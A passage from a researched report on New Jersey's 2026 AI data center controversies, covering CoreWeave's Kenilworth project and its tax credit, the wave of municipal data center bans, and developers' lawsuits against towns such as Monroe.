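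The coverage also doesn't mention a permit for the generators or an announcement that DataOne had turned them all off. Neighbors filed their latest noise lawsuit on December 2, almost four weeks after the deadline. If DataOne was still running any of the generators by then without a permit or an extension, it was violating the order, and the DEP could fine it again at the higher rates for repeat offenses.

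## The CoreWeave data center in Kenilworth, 2024 to November 2026

Kenilworth is a borough of about two square miles in Union County, roughly 90 miles north of Vineland. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs much as Nebius does, is turning part of a former pharmaceutical campus there into an AI data center. It plans to take its electricity from the grid rather than from a private power plant like DataOne's. Residents objected anyway, mostly after construction had started.

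### The Merck campus

The campus, on Galloping Hill Road near the Garden State Parkway, was once the global headquarters of the drug company Merck. It covers more than 100 acres and has about 2 million square feet of buildings. Investors led by the property company Onyx Equities bought it in February 2023 and now call it the Northeast Science and Technology Center, or NEST.

On October 28, 2024, Onyx announced that CoreWeave had leased all of 11 NEST, a former laboratory and factory. CoreWeave planned to invest $1.2 billion and the landlords more than $50 million, according to the announcement, PR Newswire's *COREWEAVE SIGNS 280,000 SF LEASE* (2024). The building would be CoreWeave's first data center in New Jersey, the company's home state.

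In August 2025 a company related to CoreWeave bought the building and 27 adjacent acres, according to a memo in the *Agenda for Board Meeting of the Authority November 12, 2025* (2025) of the New Jersey Economic Development Authority (NJEDA), which awards state tax credits. The CoreWeave subsidiary that will run the data center still has a 15-year lease, but CoreWeave has an indirect stake in the landlord.

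### How the borough approved it

Kenilworth used the same redevelopment law as Vineland, but it gave up the power to force the owner to sell. Most of the dates below come from the borough's *Authorizing Funding Agreement with CoreWeave, Inc. for Pre-Development Activities* (2025) and its *Resolution Repealing and Replacing Resolution No. 25-129* (2025).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 21, 2024 | Council asks the planning board to investigate the campus |
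| April 29, 2024 | Planning board finishes its hearing and recommends redevelopment |
| May 15, 2024 | Council declares the campus an area in need of redevelopment |
| September 18, 2024 | Council adopts the redevelopment plan |
| October 28, 2024 | Onyx announces CoreWeave's lease |
| May 7, 2025 | Council conditionally names another company, apparently Onyx's, as redeveloper |
| August 20, 2025 | Council approves a funding agreement with CoreWeave |
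| September 15, 2025 | Construction begins |
| October 15, 2025 | Council conditionally names CW Grosbeaks Nest Urban Renewal LLC, apparently CoreWeave's company, as redeveloper |

The new rules for the campus were in place nearly six weeks before the lease became public. As in Vineland, residents who wanted to influence the rules would have had to track a redevelopment plan before they knew who would use the site.

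The August agreement required CoreWeave to deposit $75,000 to cover the borough's lawyers, planners and other advisers, "with no assurance of a particular result." The council approved that agreement and the October resolution 6 to 0 on its consent agenda.

Construction began a month before the October vote. That doesn't show CoreWeave broke any rules, since an owner can often renovate an existing building with ordinary permits. According to Citizen Portal, which publishes machine-written summaries of public meetings, a borough official called a CoreWeave permit "great news for the borough" while the terms of its PILOT were still unsettled.

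### Why the figures for cost and size differ

RE-NJ's *A.I. cloud startup CoreWeave to build $1 billion data center* probably rounded down the $1.2 billion in the lease announcement. By November 2025 the figure in NJEDA's memo was $1,757,842,000, which news reports round to $1.8 billion. CoreWeave now planned to extend the building as well as convert it.

| Square feet | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
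| 280,000 | The existing building, as leased in 2024 |
| 284,500 | The existing building, as measured in NJEDA's memo |
| 392,600 | The existing building plus 108,100 square feet of new construction |
| 400,000 | The 392,600 figure, rounded |
| 550,000 | The "data center(s)" in the borough's October 2025 resolution |

The 550,000 figure probably includes a later building that is not part of the $1.76 billion project.

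The power figures differ much more. CoreWeave described a 40 MW data center to the council in 2025, according to Citizen Portal's *CoreWeave says it will redevelop former Merck site in Kenilworth*. A March 2025 utility filing, PJM's *PSE&G Supplemental Projects*, lists a "Kenilworth Data Center" that would start at 43 MW and reach 60 MW by 2029. PJM runs the regional grid, and PSE&G is New Jersey's largest electric utility. The filing doesn't name the developer, but the size and location fit CoreWeave's project.

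Most later reports give 250 MW. Construction Owners' *NJ gives $250M data center tax break to CoreWeave* describes this as the possible demand of the fully built campus and compares it to the electricity use of about 211,000 homes. In November 2025, PJM's filing *PSE&G Supplemental Projects* (2025) listed a request from an unnamed developer in the Kenilworth area for 100 MW in 2027 and 300 MW in 2029. The request could be for CoreWeave's expansion, since 250 MW for computing plus a fifth more for cooling would come to 300 MW, but it could also be for a different project.

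The cost suggests that the $1.8 billion project is the smaller one. Epoch AI estimated Vineland's cost at $1.9 billion for about 50 MW of computing, or $38 million per MW. At that price, $1.76 billion would pay for about 46 MW, while 250 MW would cost more than $9 billion. CommercialSearch's *CoreWeave Lands $555M for $1.8B New Jersey Project*, about a $555 million loan for the work, describes a "$1.8 billion, 250-megawatt development," but the cost and capacity figures probably belong to different stages.

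### Where the electricity will come from

Mayor Linda Karlovitch told News 12 in April 2026 that CoreWeave had its own power source on the property and would not tap into "the residential grid" (Queally, 2026, *'We're going to have major issues.' Kenilworth residents push back*). She was probably referring to a substation, which lowers the voltage of electricity that arrives from elsewhere but doesn't generate any. PSE&G's *Powering Your Data Center Needs* tells developers that data centers often connect at 69 kilovolts or more and need 2.5 acres for substation equipment.

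According to the March 2025 filing, PSE&G would cut an existing 69-kilovolt line between its Roselle and Galloping Hill substations and loop it through the customer's new substation by June 2026. It would add another line, to its Stanley Terrace substation, by June 2029. The estimated cost was $66.8 million.

The mayor was right that CoreWeave won't share the low-voltage wires that run to people's homes, but it will draw on the same high-voltage network and power plants as everyone else.

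Karlovitch also said that CoreWeave would pay for all the transmission upgrades and that PSE&G had studied the load to make sure the local grid could handle it. The filing doesn't indicate who will pay. Utilities in PJM's region usually recover the cost of such projects from all the customers in their territory unless the new customer pays directly, so whether CoreWeave pays depends on its contract with PSE&G. Even if customers paid the full $66.8 million, it would be about $28 for each of PSE&G's roughly 2.4 million electricity customers, before financing costs, spread over decades.

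Paying for its grid connection doesn't offset a data center's effect on power prices. A 250 MW data center would add less than 0.2% to PJM's peak demand of about 160,000 MW, so it would hardly change anyone's bill by itself. But many such projects together can raise prices noticeably. Vineland's fuel cells would largely avoid this problem, but they would put a power plant and a gas tank in the neighborhood.

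Kenilworth should also avoid the constant engine noise that people in Vineland complain about. But the cooling equipment will still run day and night, and homes are closer than in Vineland. One resident told News 12 that he lived 200 yards from the site. The same machine would be about 13 decibels louder at that distance than at half a mile, where the first Vineland plaintiffs heard the hum.

Data centers on the grid normally keep diesel generators for power failures and run them briefly for tests. NJEDA's memo and the borough's 2025 resolutions don't mention any for Kenilworth. These generators often produce 2 or 3 MW each, so backing up 60 MW would take at least 20, and backing up 250 MW would take more than 80. Like Vineland's generators, they would need DEP permits, but they would run for far fewer hours.

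### The $250 million tax credit

NJEDA's board awarded CoreWeave the credit on November 12, 2025, under the Next New Jersey Program for AI, which the state created in July 2024 with $500 million. It was the program's only award, according to NJEDA's *Next NJ Program* (2026). The state has since repealed the program, but CoreWeave keeps its credit.

The credit is worth $50 million a year for five years. To receive all of it, CoreWeave has to do the following:

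- Invest at least $100 million in the facility and create at least 100 new full-time jobs. It has promised $1.76 billion and 143 jobs.
- Pay each of those workers at least $79,090 a year, which is 120% of Union County's median salary, and have them spend at least 80% of their working time in New Jersey.
- Keep the jobs in the state for ten years, five of them after the credits end.
- Invest $25 million in New Jersey startups. CoreWeave has not had to name them, because it plans to work with companies that don't exist yet.
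- Prove that it has met the job and investment requirements within three years of the award, or four with extensions.

The size of the award depends on both jobs and investment. It is the lowest of three amounts: $250 million, a quarter of the investment, or 0.1% of the investment for each new job. For CoreWeave, the last of these comes to:

$$0.001 \times 143 \times \$1{,}757{,}842{,}000 \approx \$251.4 \text{ million}$$

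With 142 jobs, the formula would give $249.6 million, so 143 is the smallest number of jobs that yields the full $250 million. CoreWeave very likely considered the formula when it chose its job target.

The award works out to about $1.75 million per job. NJEDA can reduce it to match actual hiring. If CoreWeave created only the minimum of 100 jobs, it would receive about $176 million under the same formula, so the cost per job would hardly change. News reports often mention only that minimum, which would suggest $2.5 million per job if the award were not reduced. Over the ten-year commitment, the award comes to about $175,000 a year for each job, about twice the average salary of $86,614 that CoreWeave expects to pay.

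Tittel (2026), in *Governor Sherrill's data center bills aren't guardrails. They're green lights*, gives a lower figure of $350,000 per job if temporary construction jobs are included. Tittel, a former director of the New Jersey Sierra Club, argues that a good project would not need the subsidy. NJEDA's staff instead emphasized the investment, which is about seven times the credit.

The credit is a very expensive way to create jobs. It makes more sense if it brought New Jersey a $1.76 billion investment that would have gone elsewhere, but CoreWeave signed its lease nine months before it applied. The program already existed when CoreWeave signed, so the company may have been counting on the money. The state made the award after construction had started. Inside Climate News' *Amid Affordability Crisis, New Jersey Hands $250 Million Tax Break* points out that Governor Sherrill, who campaigned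 on the cost of living, inherited the program from her predecessor, Phil Murphy.

### The protests of April and May 2026

The project had been public for a year and a half before opposition became visible. Brent Krueger, who lived 200 yards away, said people heard about it only through social media. By April 19, more than 1,500 people had signed a petition to stop construction, a large number for a borough of about 8,000, though some signers probably lived in other towns. Residents worried about flooding, water quality and electricity bills.

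Karlovitch answered that the cooling system was closed-loop and would avoid "continuous use of local water." She gave no figure for annual water use, and some closed-loop systems still evaporate water outdoors to get rid of heat. She also said that CoreWeave was filling the gap in jobs and tax revenue left by Merck's departure.

The planning board had the data center on its agenda for April 28. News 12 did not report the outcome of that meeting in its later coverage. The agenda listing suggests that part of the project still needed the board's attention, even though officials were describing the approvals as finished.

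On May 6, dozens of people from around the county protested outside borough hall with cowbells and whistles, then filled the council meeting. High school students had gone door to door to get neighbors to come, according to Construction Owners' *New Jersey Residents Rally Against Proposed $1.8B Data Center in Kenilworth* (2026). Shawn Smith, who lives across from the site entrance, didn't believe new power lines would keep the project from affecting his bills. William Daughtry said he "wasn't notified at all." Diane Moxley, from neighboring Garwood, said it might be too late to stop the project but hoped a large turnout would make officials listen.

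Karlovitch, who attended remotely, said the council had approved the sale of the land to CoreWeave in 2025 and the planning board had signed off on the redevelopment (Queally, 2026, *Union County Residents Protest Proposed AI Data Center in Kenilworth*). The land was privately owned, so she may have meant the council's votes on the funding agreement and the redeveloper. Borough leaders told the crowd that the time to stop the project had long passed.

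Opponents rallied again before a planning board meeting on May 19. Krosnowski (2026) reported in *Residents protest Kenilworth data center* that three state legislators were planning a bill to end the tax credit.

The project's named supporters are officials and businesses, including the mayor, Murphy, Onyx and PSE&G. News 12's reports quote no resident in favor, but people who approve of a project or don't mind it rarely go to protests against it. CoreWeave said it was committed to "ongoing engagement" and that its facility would be "a responsible neighbor."

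### The residents' group and the tax deal

By November, some opponents were seeking bans in neighboring towns. *Angry residents in this NJ town are seeking neighboring data center bans* (2026), a short item on the website Data Center Reporter, describes a Kenilworth woman who learned about the data center only once it was under construction. She formed a group that has been alerting nearby towns and has helped win bans in some of them. Those bans can block future projects but do not affect CoreWeave's.

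The data center was still under construction in November, and news coverage through early December doesn't report any part of it running. Its opening date is uncertain. In April, a CoreWeave representative told the council the work would be finished within a few months, according to News 12 (2026), while the mayor expected it to take until the end of 2027. CoreWeave's schedule in the NJEDA memo has construction ending on December 31, 2026, and the business opening on January 4, 2027.

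The borough council was due to consider two agreements with CoreWeave on December 2, but both were missing from the public agenda packet, according to Mark (2026) in *City Pushes $1.8B AI Data Center Deal Before Residents Can READ IT*, a brief post with a livestream of the protest. CoreWeave also wanted a 30-year tax deal, and Mark gives December 16 as the date of the final vote on it.

The tax deal had probably been part of the plan since at least October 2025. New Jersey allows PILOTs of up to 30 years only for companies organized as "urban renewal" entities, and the redeveloper the council chose that month has those words in its name. Vineland's exemption, by comparison, lasts five years. Kenilworth residents may have been too late to stop the building, but they could still try to influence how much tax CoreWeave would pay on it.

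## How the town bans spread, February to December 2026

Residents of Vineland and Kenilworth found out about their data centers too late to prevent them. Other New Jersey towns could still ban data centers before a developer applied to build one. By late October 2026, 122 of the state's 564 municipalities had passed a ban or restriction, including many that had no project to stop.

### How a ban becomes law

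A ban ordinance adds data centers to the prohibited uses in a town's zoning code. Zoning codes generally allow only the uses they list, so a code that doesn't mention data centers may already exclude them. But without an explicit ban, a developer can argue that a data center is a kind of warehouse, office or factory.

The procedure is the same as for other zoning changes:

1. The council introduces the ordinance and votes on it for the first time.
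2. The planning board has up to 35 days to report whether the ordinance fits the master plan, which sets out how the town wants to use its land.
3. The town clerk notifies the county planning board and neighboring towns at least 10 days before the public hearing.
4. The council holds the hearing and takes a final vote, usually on the same night.
5. The clerk publishes a notice, and the ban takes effect at once or within a few weeks.

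Towns can adopt a ban quickly. Andover Township, in the state's rural northwest, introduced its ban on May 12, had its land use board review it on May 19 and adopted it on May 28, according to Township Journal (2026). Cherry Hill took two weeks, and Jersey City took seven weeks from its planning board's vote.

The planning board only advises. If it finds that a ban conflicts with the master plan, the council can still adopt the ban by a majority of its full membership, but it must record its reasons. *Jackson Votes To Ban Data Centers* (Vosseller, 2026) reports that some people in Jackson Township feared the ban would fail because of a recent planning board decision, but the council passed it 4 to 1. A board can also improve a draft. In Hamilton Township, Atlantic County, the board had concerns about how the ordinance described data centers. The township committee postponed its vote and then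 passed a temporary ban while officials worked on a version that could survive a lawsuit, according to WOND's *Hamilton Township Data Centers*.

New Jersey law makes a lasting ban easier to pass than a temporary one. A town can halt development applications for no more than six months, and only if a qualified health professional states in writing that residents face a clear and imminent danger. Galloway passed a six-month moratorium on July 14 and Mullica passed one on October 27, according to *County and Municipal Master Plans and Ordinances* from the Pinelands Commission, the state agency that reviews local zoning in the Pinelands. If Galloway's moratorium took effect when the council adopted it, it will expire in mid-January 2027.

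This rule probably led some towns to ban data centers when they mainly wanted time to study them. Medford's mayor, Michael Czyzyk, described his town's permanent ban as a precaution "until we know full well what the impacts of data centers will be."

### The text that towns copied

Many of the bans derive from a model text that Warren County, another rural area in the northwest, sent to all 22 of its municipalities in 2025. ANJEC (2026), the association of local environmental commissions, also distributes it. The Pinelands Alliance (2026) published its own version in February, which is nearly word for word the same as Warren County's. Both titles misspell "designate" as "desiginate." The Alliance removed the word "rural" before "character," added a mention of wildlife habitat and left a blank for the county's name, so that a city or suburb anywhere in the state could use it.

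The model defines a data center as a facility "used primarily for the storage, management, and processing of digital or electronic data." It prohibits all data centers, and "any and all uses related to the same," in every zone of the town. The definition has no minimum size or power use, so it would cover a 27,000-square-foot building as well as a 300 MW campus.

It also has no exemption for small server rooms. The word "primarily" should protect a hospital or a school, since the building has another main purpose, but someone could argue that the server room is itself a "facility." A company that wanted a separate small building for its own servers would probably need a variance. Shamong Township adopted a ban on October 6 and had to amend it five weeks later. The amendment defined "Accessory Server Room," changed the definition of a data center and corrected a reference to the wrong section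 of the code. Stafford passed a second data center ordinance eight weeks after its first.

Cherry Hill avoided this problem by hiring a planner, Christopher Dochney, before it voted. Its ordinance allows server rooms that a business uses for its own files and prohibits centers for AI or cloud storage. Dochney had recommended limiting server rooms to 10% of a building's floor area and barring them from hosting other companies' data. He also worried that "a clever attorney" could call a data center a factory that processes digital materials, so the ordinance defines manufacturing as processing physical materials.

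Other towns found that their codes had long allowed data centers under different names. North Hanover removed "electronic data processing facilities" from its permitted uses, and Jersey City removed "cyber hotels."

Most of the model consists of recitals, the clauses beginning with "whereas" that explain why the council is acting. They have no legal force, but a judge may consider them when deciding whether a ban has a reasonable basis. The recitals cite noise, air quality, groundwater, tree cutting and a rise of more than 20% in energy costs. They also state that large data centers can use 3 to 5 million gallons of water a day, including the water used to generate their electricity. That figure fits some hyperscale sites but is far too high for Vineland, where DataOne's engineer expects cooling to use about 8 million gallons a year. A town that copies the recitals without studying its own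 land and water has a weaker record to show a court. In *NJ mayor called data center bans 'irresponsible'* (Hayes, 2026), New Jersey planner Beth McManus says that towns without such an analysis risk being sued and losing.

### Three councils that changed course

On February 18, New Brunswick's city council voted unanimously to remove data centers from the redevelopment plan for 100 Jersey Avenue and restore a planned park, less than two weeks after the public heard of the data center proposed there (Knapp, 2026, *New Brunswick rejects data center plan following public backlash*). The room was too small for the crowd, and dozens of people chanted outside City Hall. The proposed building would have covered 27,000 square feet, less than 4% of the floor area of Vineland's two data center buildings.

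New Brunswick's vote covered one site and was not a citywide ban on data centers. The city gave up little, because the data center was a small part of a 22-acre redevelopment that still included about 600 apartments. City officials said they had never finalized the data center. But the case gave opponents elsewhere an early example of a council backing down.

Monroe Township, in Gloucester County, had more at stake because Hexa Builders wanted to build a 1.6-million-square-foot project on 159 acres of farmland there. The project had no tenant. The council had added data centers to the site's redevelopment plan in 2025. Councilman John Valentine had supported the change because he expected a data center to have about 20 employees, while a large warehouse would bring 700 or 800 trucks around the clock. "I didn't know what a data center was," he told Zaffarese (2026) for *Data Center in Monroe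 Twp. Shuttered Before Development Starts*.

Jonathan Duff, a law student who volunteered for the Pinelands Alliance, wrote to every council member in January. Only Valentine answered, and the two of them drafted an ordinance. On March 11 more than 100 people came to a meeting that ran past midnight. Most of them had heard about the plan on social media only days before. The rest of the council still supported the project that night. Five days later, after officials had met with environmental groups, Mayor Gregory Wolfe announced in a video that the town would remove data centers from the plan and look for a lawful way to ban them everywhere in town.

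Valentine objected that removing data centers from one plan would let a later council put them back. Wolfe wanted more time, so that the town would not "create an unlawful ordinance, rush it, get sued, lose in court." On April 22 the council unanimously passed two ordinances, one for the Hexa site and one for the whole township, as South Jersey Media's *‘Government at its best’* describes. A redevelopment plan can override ordinary zoning, so a townwide ban alone might have left the Hexa site open. Manchester Township, which had also permitted data centers on a redevelopment site in 2025, repealed that permission in September.

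In July Monroe added rules on generators and on large commercial and industrial facilities. These rules may give the township some protection if a court strikes down the ban. Hexa has sued, as developers have in Andover and Montgomery.

Andover officials had rezoned a former airport to allow a data center on more than 90 acres. At a meeting on May 7, residents berated the township committee and police forcibly removed a speaker. Videos of the meeting spread widely. Days later the committee announced that it would ban data centers instead, and it voted unanimously to do so on May 28.

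Mayor Tom Walsh reluctantly gave up the idea because of the conflict it caused, not because he had concluded that the data center would harm the town. He estimated that 60% of the crowd came from Andover and 40% from elsewhere, and said that many people had supported the project. In *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers* (Hayes, 2026), he admitted that he had been "naive" about the reaction and said that "all the money in the world isn't worth the divisiveness."

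### Bans with nothing to stop

In Millville, which borders Vineland, a company called A1 Data promoted a 66-acre data center campus online. The city's commissioners banned data centers on May 19. In *Millville bans data centers, killing largest proposed facility in New Jersey history*, Carmona (2026) put the project at 2.6 million square feet and 1.4 gigawatts, enough power for more than a million homes. But city officials told New Jersey 101.5 that A1 Data never submitted a plan, and Mayor Dan Dixon said the ban was not a response to any specific proposal, according to a report on WOBM's website.

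The 1.4-gigawatt figure for Millville deserves some skepticism. It is nearly five times the capacity planned for Vineland, on a much smaller site, which works out to about 21 MW per acre compared with Vineland's 3. It is also more than three times the combined peak demand of all 39 data center sites that PSE&G served in 2025. The ban did close the site to a more realistic developer, but a website is too weak a source to support the claim that the ban defeated a 1.4-gigawatt data center.

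Medford's council voted unanimously in June to ban data centers, with no application pending. Some people at the hearing wondered whether the township was acting too early, given how fast the technology is changing. Czyzyk answered that the council could amend the ordinance later, and that he would consider a data center that brought in money without harming residents, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Medford bans data centers within town limits amid public debate about AI* (2026).

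Cherry Hill followed with another unanimous vote on July 27. Mayor David Fleisher said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Cherry Hill joins a growing list of South Jersey municipalities* (2026) that no developer had approached the township "and we wanted to keep it that way." He did not want the town to be a "guinea pig."

Jersey City's ordinance is narrower. The council voted unanimously on August 19 to remove data centers from the permitted uses in its industrial district. The change does not affect the roughly five data centers already inside downtown office buildings. The city's 2020 master plan had recommended the change, well before the current protests, according to HudPost's *Jersey City Council Bans Data Centers From Industrial Zones* (2026). Mayor James Solomon wanted the land for businesses that hire more people.

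Jackson voted on its ban on August 25, and Ken Bressi cast the only vote against it. Councilman Chris Pollak, who introduced the ban, said nobody was trying to build a data center in the township, but he believed more than half of it was pinelands or wetlands.

A ban was an easy decision for some towns. Asbury Park covers 1.4 square miles, and its mayor, Tom Moor, said there was no place to put a data center anyway. The number of bans is therefore a better measure of public opinion than of how much construction they have prevented.

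### How many towns have banned data centers

The published counts rose slowly until late August and then more than doubled in about a week.

| Date in 2026 | Count | Who counted | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| About July 1 | 20 | The New Jersey Democrat | Bans passed in the previous six months |
| July 13 | 25 | CRAN | Bans, up to Neptune's |
| August 12 | 32 | CRAN | Bans, up to Bayonne's |
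| August 25 | 38 | CRAN | Bans, up to Jackson's |
| September 2 | 93 | CRAN | Bans, after a wider search |
| September 2 | 109 | ANJEC and the Pinelands Alliance | Permanent and temporary bans, introduced or passed |
| October 28 | 122 | ANJEC | "Bans or restrictions" passed, with 13 more introduced |
| December 2 | More than 120 | Hayes, citing ANJEC | Described as bans |

The Climate Revolution Action Network (CRAN) is a group of young climate activists that campaigns for the bans. Its founder, Ben Dziobek, explained the jump in *Nearly 100 NJ towns have banned data centers* (Hayes, 2026). CRAN and its allies had helped pass nearly 40 bans, close to the 38 it had been announcing. Dziobek then did "deep research" and found many more that towns had passed without CRAN. The count therefore rose by about 55 in the last week of August without that many towns passing bans that week. Warren County's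 bans could account for a good part of the difference, since 14 municipalities there had adopted the county's model by then.

The Pinelands Alliance's *From Pinelands to Highlands* (2026), published on the same day as the figure of 93, gives a figure of 109. This is higher partly because it includes moratoriums and ordinances that councils had introduced but not yet passed.

The figure "more than 120" comes from ANJEC's October list, which gives a count of 122. That count excludes pending ordinances, which ANJEC counted separately. It probably excludes moratoriums too, because the list names six towns that had passed or proposed them, and the four in Atlantic and Essex counties are not in the table of bans. But the 122 includes "restrictions" as well as bans. The table marks Jersey City as "passed" although its ordinance applies to only one type of district. Hammonton is in the table only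 because its existing zoning does not permit data centers, though ANJEC may not have counted it as a ban.

The list also wrongly places Alexandria, a Hunterdon County township, in Hudson County, and puts Little Egg Harbor in the wrong county too. Its Atlantic County entries omit Estell Manor, which prohibited data centers in all zones on October 13. It is fair to say that about 120 towns have banned or restricted data centers. Somewhat fewer have a permanent ban covering the whole town, and nobody has published an exact figure for those.

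### Who pushed the bans, and how far Vineland was the example

CRAN trained residents to speak at public meetings, helped bring people to those meetings and shared the Pinelands Alliance's model with dozens of local officials. In Millville, it spent months bringing together teenage activists and long-established farming families. *Bayonne says no to new data centers* (Brodner, 2026) reports that the Bayonne campaign began in December 2025 over a plan for a data center there, and that Sharon Ashe-Nadrowski made a ban part of her mayoral platform. She signed the ordinance in August.

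After the first few bans, towns began copying their neighbors. "It's a feedback loop," Dziobek said. Hardyston introduced a ban the day before Andover adopted its own, after residents noticed that zoning allowed data centers on a 64-acre parcel the township owned. Councils also have a practical reason to follow a neighbor's ban, because developers may look next at towns without one.

The bans had support from both parties. The sponsor of Jackson's ban is a Republican, and so is Howell's mayor, who worked with residents and CRAN on a ban there, according to Insider NJ's *Howell Becomes the Latest New Jersey Municipality to Ban Data Centers*. Asbury Park's mayor is a Democrat. Neptune put data centers and immigration detention centers in the same ordinance, which a Republican council would have been unlikely to do. Stockton University's *Stockton Poll* (2026) found that most of the 642 registered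 voters surveyed in April would support a local ban. Officials who supported local bans disagreed about a statewide halt. Pollak opposed one, while Daniel Croson, a Republican on the township committee in Warren, Somerset County, wanted one.

Vineland influenced nearby towns most. Duff told Monroe's council that Hexa's plan was the first data center proposal after Vineland and that more would follow if the council allowed it. Scott Montgomery's recording of the hum was circulating that month, and Vineland's Sustain SJ met with Monroe's officials. Sustain SJ's chair, Matt Williams, said in Food & Water Watch's *Monroe Township, New Jersey Bans AI Data Centers* (2026) that Monroe had shown local government could step in despite the "redevelopment loopholes" his group had fought in Cumberland County. Millville, Deerfield and Franklin, which border Vineland, have passed bans, as have 11 of the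 24 municipalities in Gloucester County, to the north.

The movement began before Vineland's protests. Warren County wrote its model in 2025, before the hum became news. Pemberton Township banned data centers in mid-February 2026, weeks before Montgomery's video, and Councilman Harry Harper said years of fighting warehouses had made the ban an obvious step. A resident had brought in a draft ordinance, which the town's lawyers then polished. In New Brunswick, several speakers talked about electricity bills, which had risen by about 20% across the state the previous summer. People could play a recording from Vineland or visit the site, but rising bills gave towns far from Vineland their own reason to object.

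### The case against the bans

The most concrete objection to the bans is the lost revenue. Walsh said a data center could have paid Andover $5 million a year for 30 years under a PILOT, or more than $800 a year for each of the township's roughly 6,000 residents. New Jersey towns keep 95% of the payments from a long-term PILOT and pass the rest to the county, so the deal would have been especially good for the township's budget. The developer had not signed an agreement, so the figure was only a possibility, but a small town would struggle to find another taxpayer of that size. Kenilworth's mayor made the same argument for CoreWeave.

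The New Jersey Business & Industry Association and the electricians' union, the IBEW, have campaigned together against the bans. Their leaders, Michele Siekerka and Bernie Corrigan, wrote that New Jersey should try to lead in AI and that data centers bring skilled construction work, according to The New Jersey Democrat's *DATA CENTERS UNDER FIRE*. Electricians have a stake because wiring and power equipment make up so much of a data center, but most of the work ends when the building is finished. At Vineland, Nebius expects about five times as many construction jobs as permanent ones.

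Mount Laurel's Democratic mayor, Stephen Steglik, called other towns' bans "theater" in November. He argued that towns cannot lawfully ban a type of industry and that passing an ordinance likely to bring a lawsuit would be "irresponsible." Dziobek replied that developers had sued only towns that passed bans after a project was underway, so the safest time to pass one is before anyone applies. Hayes found that Pennoni Associates, an engineering firm that works on data centers, had given Steglik and his running mate $6,500 of the roughly $50,000 they raised. Steglik said the contributions complied with the law and that Pennoni had not approached the town about a data center.

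Bans may also move data centers without reducing their number. More than 400 New Jersey municipalities had no ban in October, and a developer can try any of them. At the New Brunswick hearing, a Rutgers student argued that such projects often end up in communities with fewer resources to cope with them. Some Jersey City council members wanted the state to act so that towns would not have to fight projects one at a time. Displacement so far is hard to measure because many of the towns with bans had no developer to turn away. But demand for sites remains strong. PSE&G projected that its data center customers' peak demand would grow from 394 MW in 2025 to 3,084 MW by the summer of 2031.

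New Jersey shares a regional grid, PJM, with 12 other states and Washington, D.C. Abe Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Hayes that most of the effect on New Jersey's electricity prices comes from data centers in other states. If Jersey City turns away a data center and the developer builds it in Pennsylvania, the data center will compete for much of the same power. A ban can keep noise, exhaust and heavy water use out of a town, but it can do very little about the electricity bills that many residents came to complain about.

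### What a ban cannot stop

In New Jersey, a town generally has to judge an application by the rules in force on the day the developer filed it. In Holmdel, a developer applied to build a data center at Bell Works, the former Bell Labs complex, before the township adopted its ban. The township is considering it under the old zoning, according to Public Record NJ's *Middletown Township Introduces Ordinance to Ban Data Centers* (2026). Fleisher was referring to such cases when he said that once a developer has applied, "legally it might be too late."

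A developer who arrives after a ban can still ask the zoning board for a use variance. The variance normally needs five votes on a seven-member board, and Dochney described it as generally the hardest land use approval to get. A later council can also repeal a ban through the same steps used to pass it, perhaps in as little as two weeks.

Town bans have the least effect on projects that already have approvals. Bans in neighboring towns do not affect CoreWeave's building in Kenilworth or DataOne's in Vineland. Vineland was not on ANJEC's list in October. If its council passed a ban now, the ban could keep out a second developer and might limit a future expansion that needed new approval, but DataOne could still finish the two buildings and the power plant that the planning board approved in August.

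## The lawsuits over the bans, May to December 2026

Developers sued three of the New Jersey towns that banned data centers: Monroe in June 2026, and Andover and Montgomery in July. News coverage through early December reports no ruling on whether any of these bans is valid. The Monroe case has produced the most argument, much of which may depend on one document that the developer did not include with its application.

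### What a town has to show

New Jersey towns get their zoning power from the Municipal Land Use Law of 1975. Section 40:55D-62 of the state's statutes lets a town's governing body decide which land uses to allow and where. The Ocean County Board of Commissioners cites this section in a resolution on data centers as the source of a town's authority over them.

Courts presume that a zoning ordinance is valid. Under *Bow & Arrow Manor v. Town of West Orange* (1973), a challenger must prove that the ordinance is clearly arbitrary or unreasonable, or that it plainly conflicts with the statute or the basic principles of zoning. Judges cannot strike down a ban just because they think strict noise and water rules would have been wiser.

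The town does need a planning reason, however. In *Riggs v. Township of Long Beach* (1988), the New Jersey Supreme Court set four requirements for a zoning ordinance:

- It must serve at least one of the purposes in section 40:55D-2, such as protecting public health or the environment.
- It must fit the town's master plan, unless the council records its reasons.
- It must respect constitutional rights.
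- The town must follow the correct procedure in adopting it.

Long Beach lost because the court concluded that the town had rezoned land in order to buy it more cheaply. A town doesn't have to commission a study before it votes, but a study makes its reasons easier to defend.

A town may change its zoning in response to a project it doesn't want. In *Manalapan Realty v. Township Committee of Manalapan* (1995), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld an amendment that kept a Home Depot out of a planned shopping center. At the time, a town could usually apply a new rule to an application it had not yet decided.

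The legislature ended that with the time-of-application rule in section 40:55D-10.5, which took effect in 2011. Because of this rule, Holmdel is considering a data center under its old zoning. The section makes an exception for later rules on health and public safety. The leading case is *Dunbar Homes v. Zoning Board of Adjustment of Franklin Township* (2018). Dunbar applied to build apartments just before a zoning change that barred them took effect, but it left out some required documents. The state Supreme Court ruled that the old rules protect a developer only once it has submitted the form and every document that local ordinances require. A board can't remove this protection by wrongly calling an application incomplete, because a court can check whether anything was missing.

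Section 40:55D-49 separately protects developers with preliminary site plan approval. For three years, the town generally can't change the rules for the use and layout that the board approved.

### Why the dates matter in Monroe

Monroe's planning board gave Hexa Builders preliminary approval for two warehouses, not the 1.6-million-square-foot data center Hayes describes. Janoski (2026), in *Developer challenges Gloucester County data center ban on free-speech grounds*, gives their sizes as about 522,000 and 1.1 million square feet and reports that Hexa planned to convert the larger one into a data center. The approval therefore protects the warehouses, and Hexa's right to build a data center depends on an amended application it filed later.

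McKillop (2026), in *New Jersey Data Center Bans Draw a Second Developer Lawsuit*, gives the sequence:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The council allows data centers on Hexa's site |
| January 8, 2026 | The planning board approves two warehouses |
| Late January | The council asks the board to write standards for data centers |
| March 11 | The council pulls the draft standards from its agenda |
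| March 25 | The council introduces an ordinance removing data centers from the site's plan |
| April 8 | The council introduces the townwide ban, and Hexa applies to turn one warehouse into a data center |
| April 22 | The council adopts both ordinances |
| May 12 | The planning board declares Hexa's application incomplete |
| May 13 | Both ordinances take effect |
| June 5 | Hexa sues |

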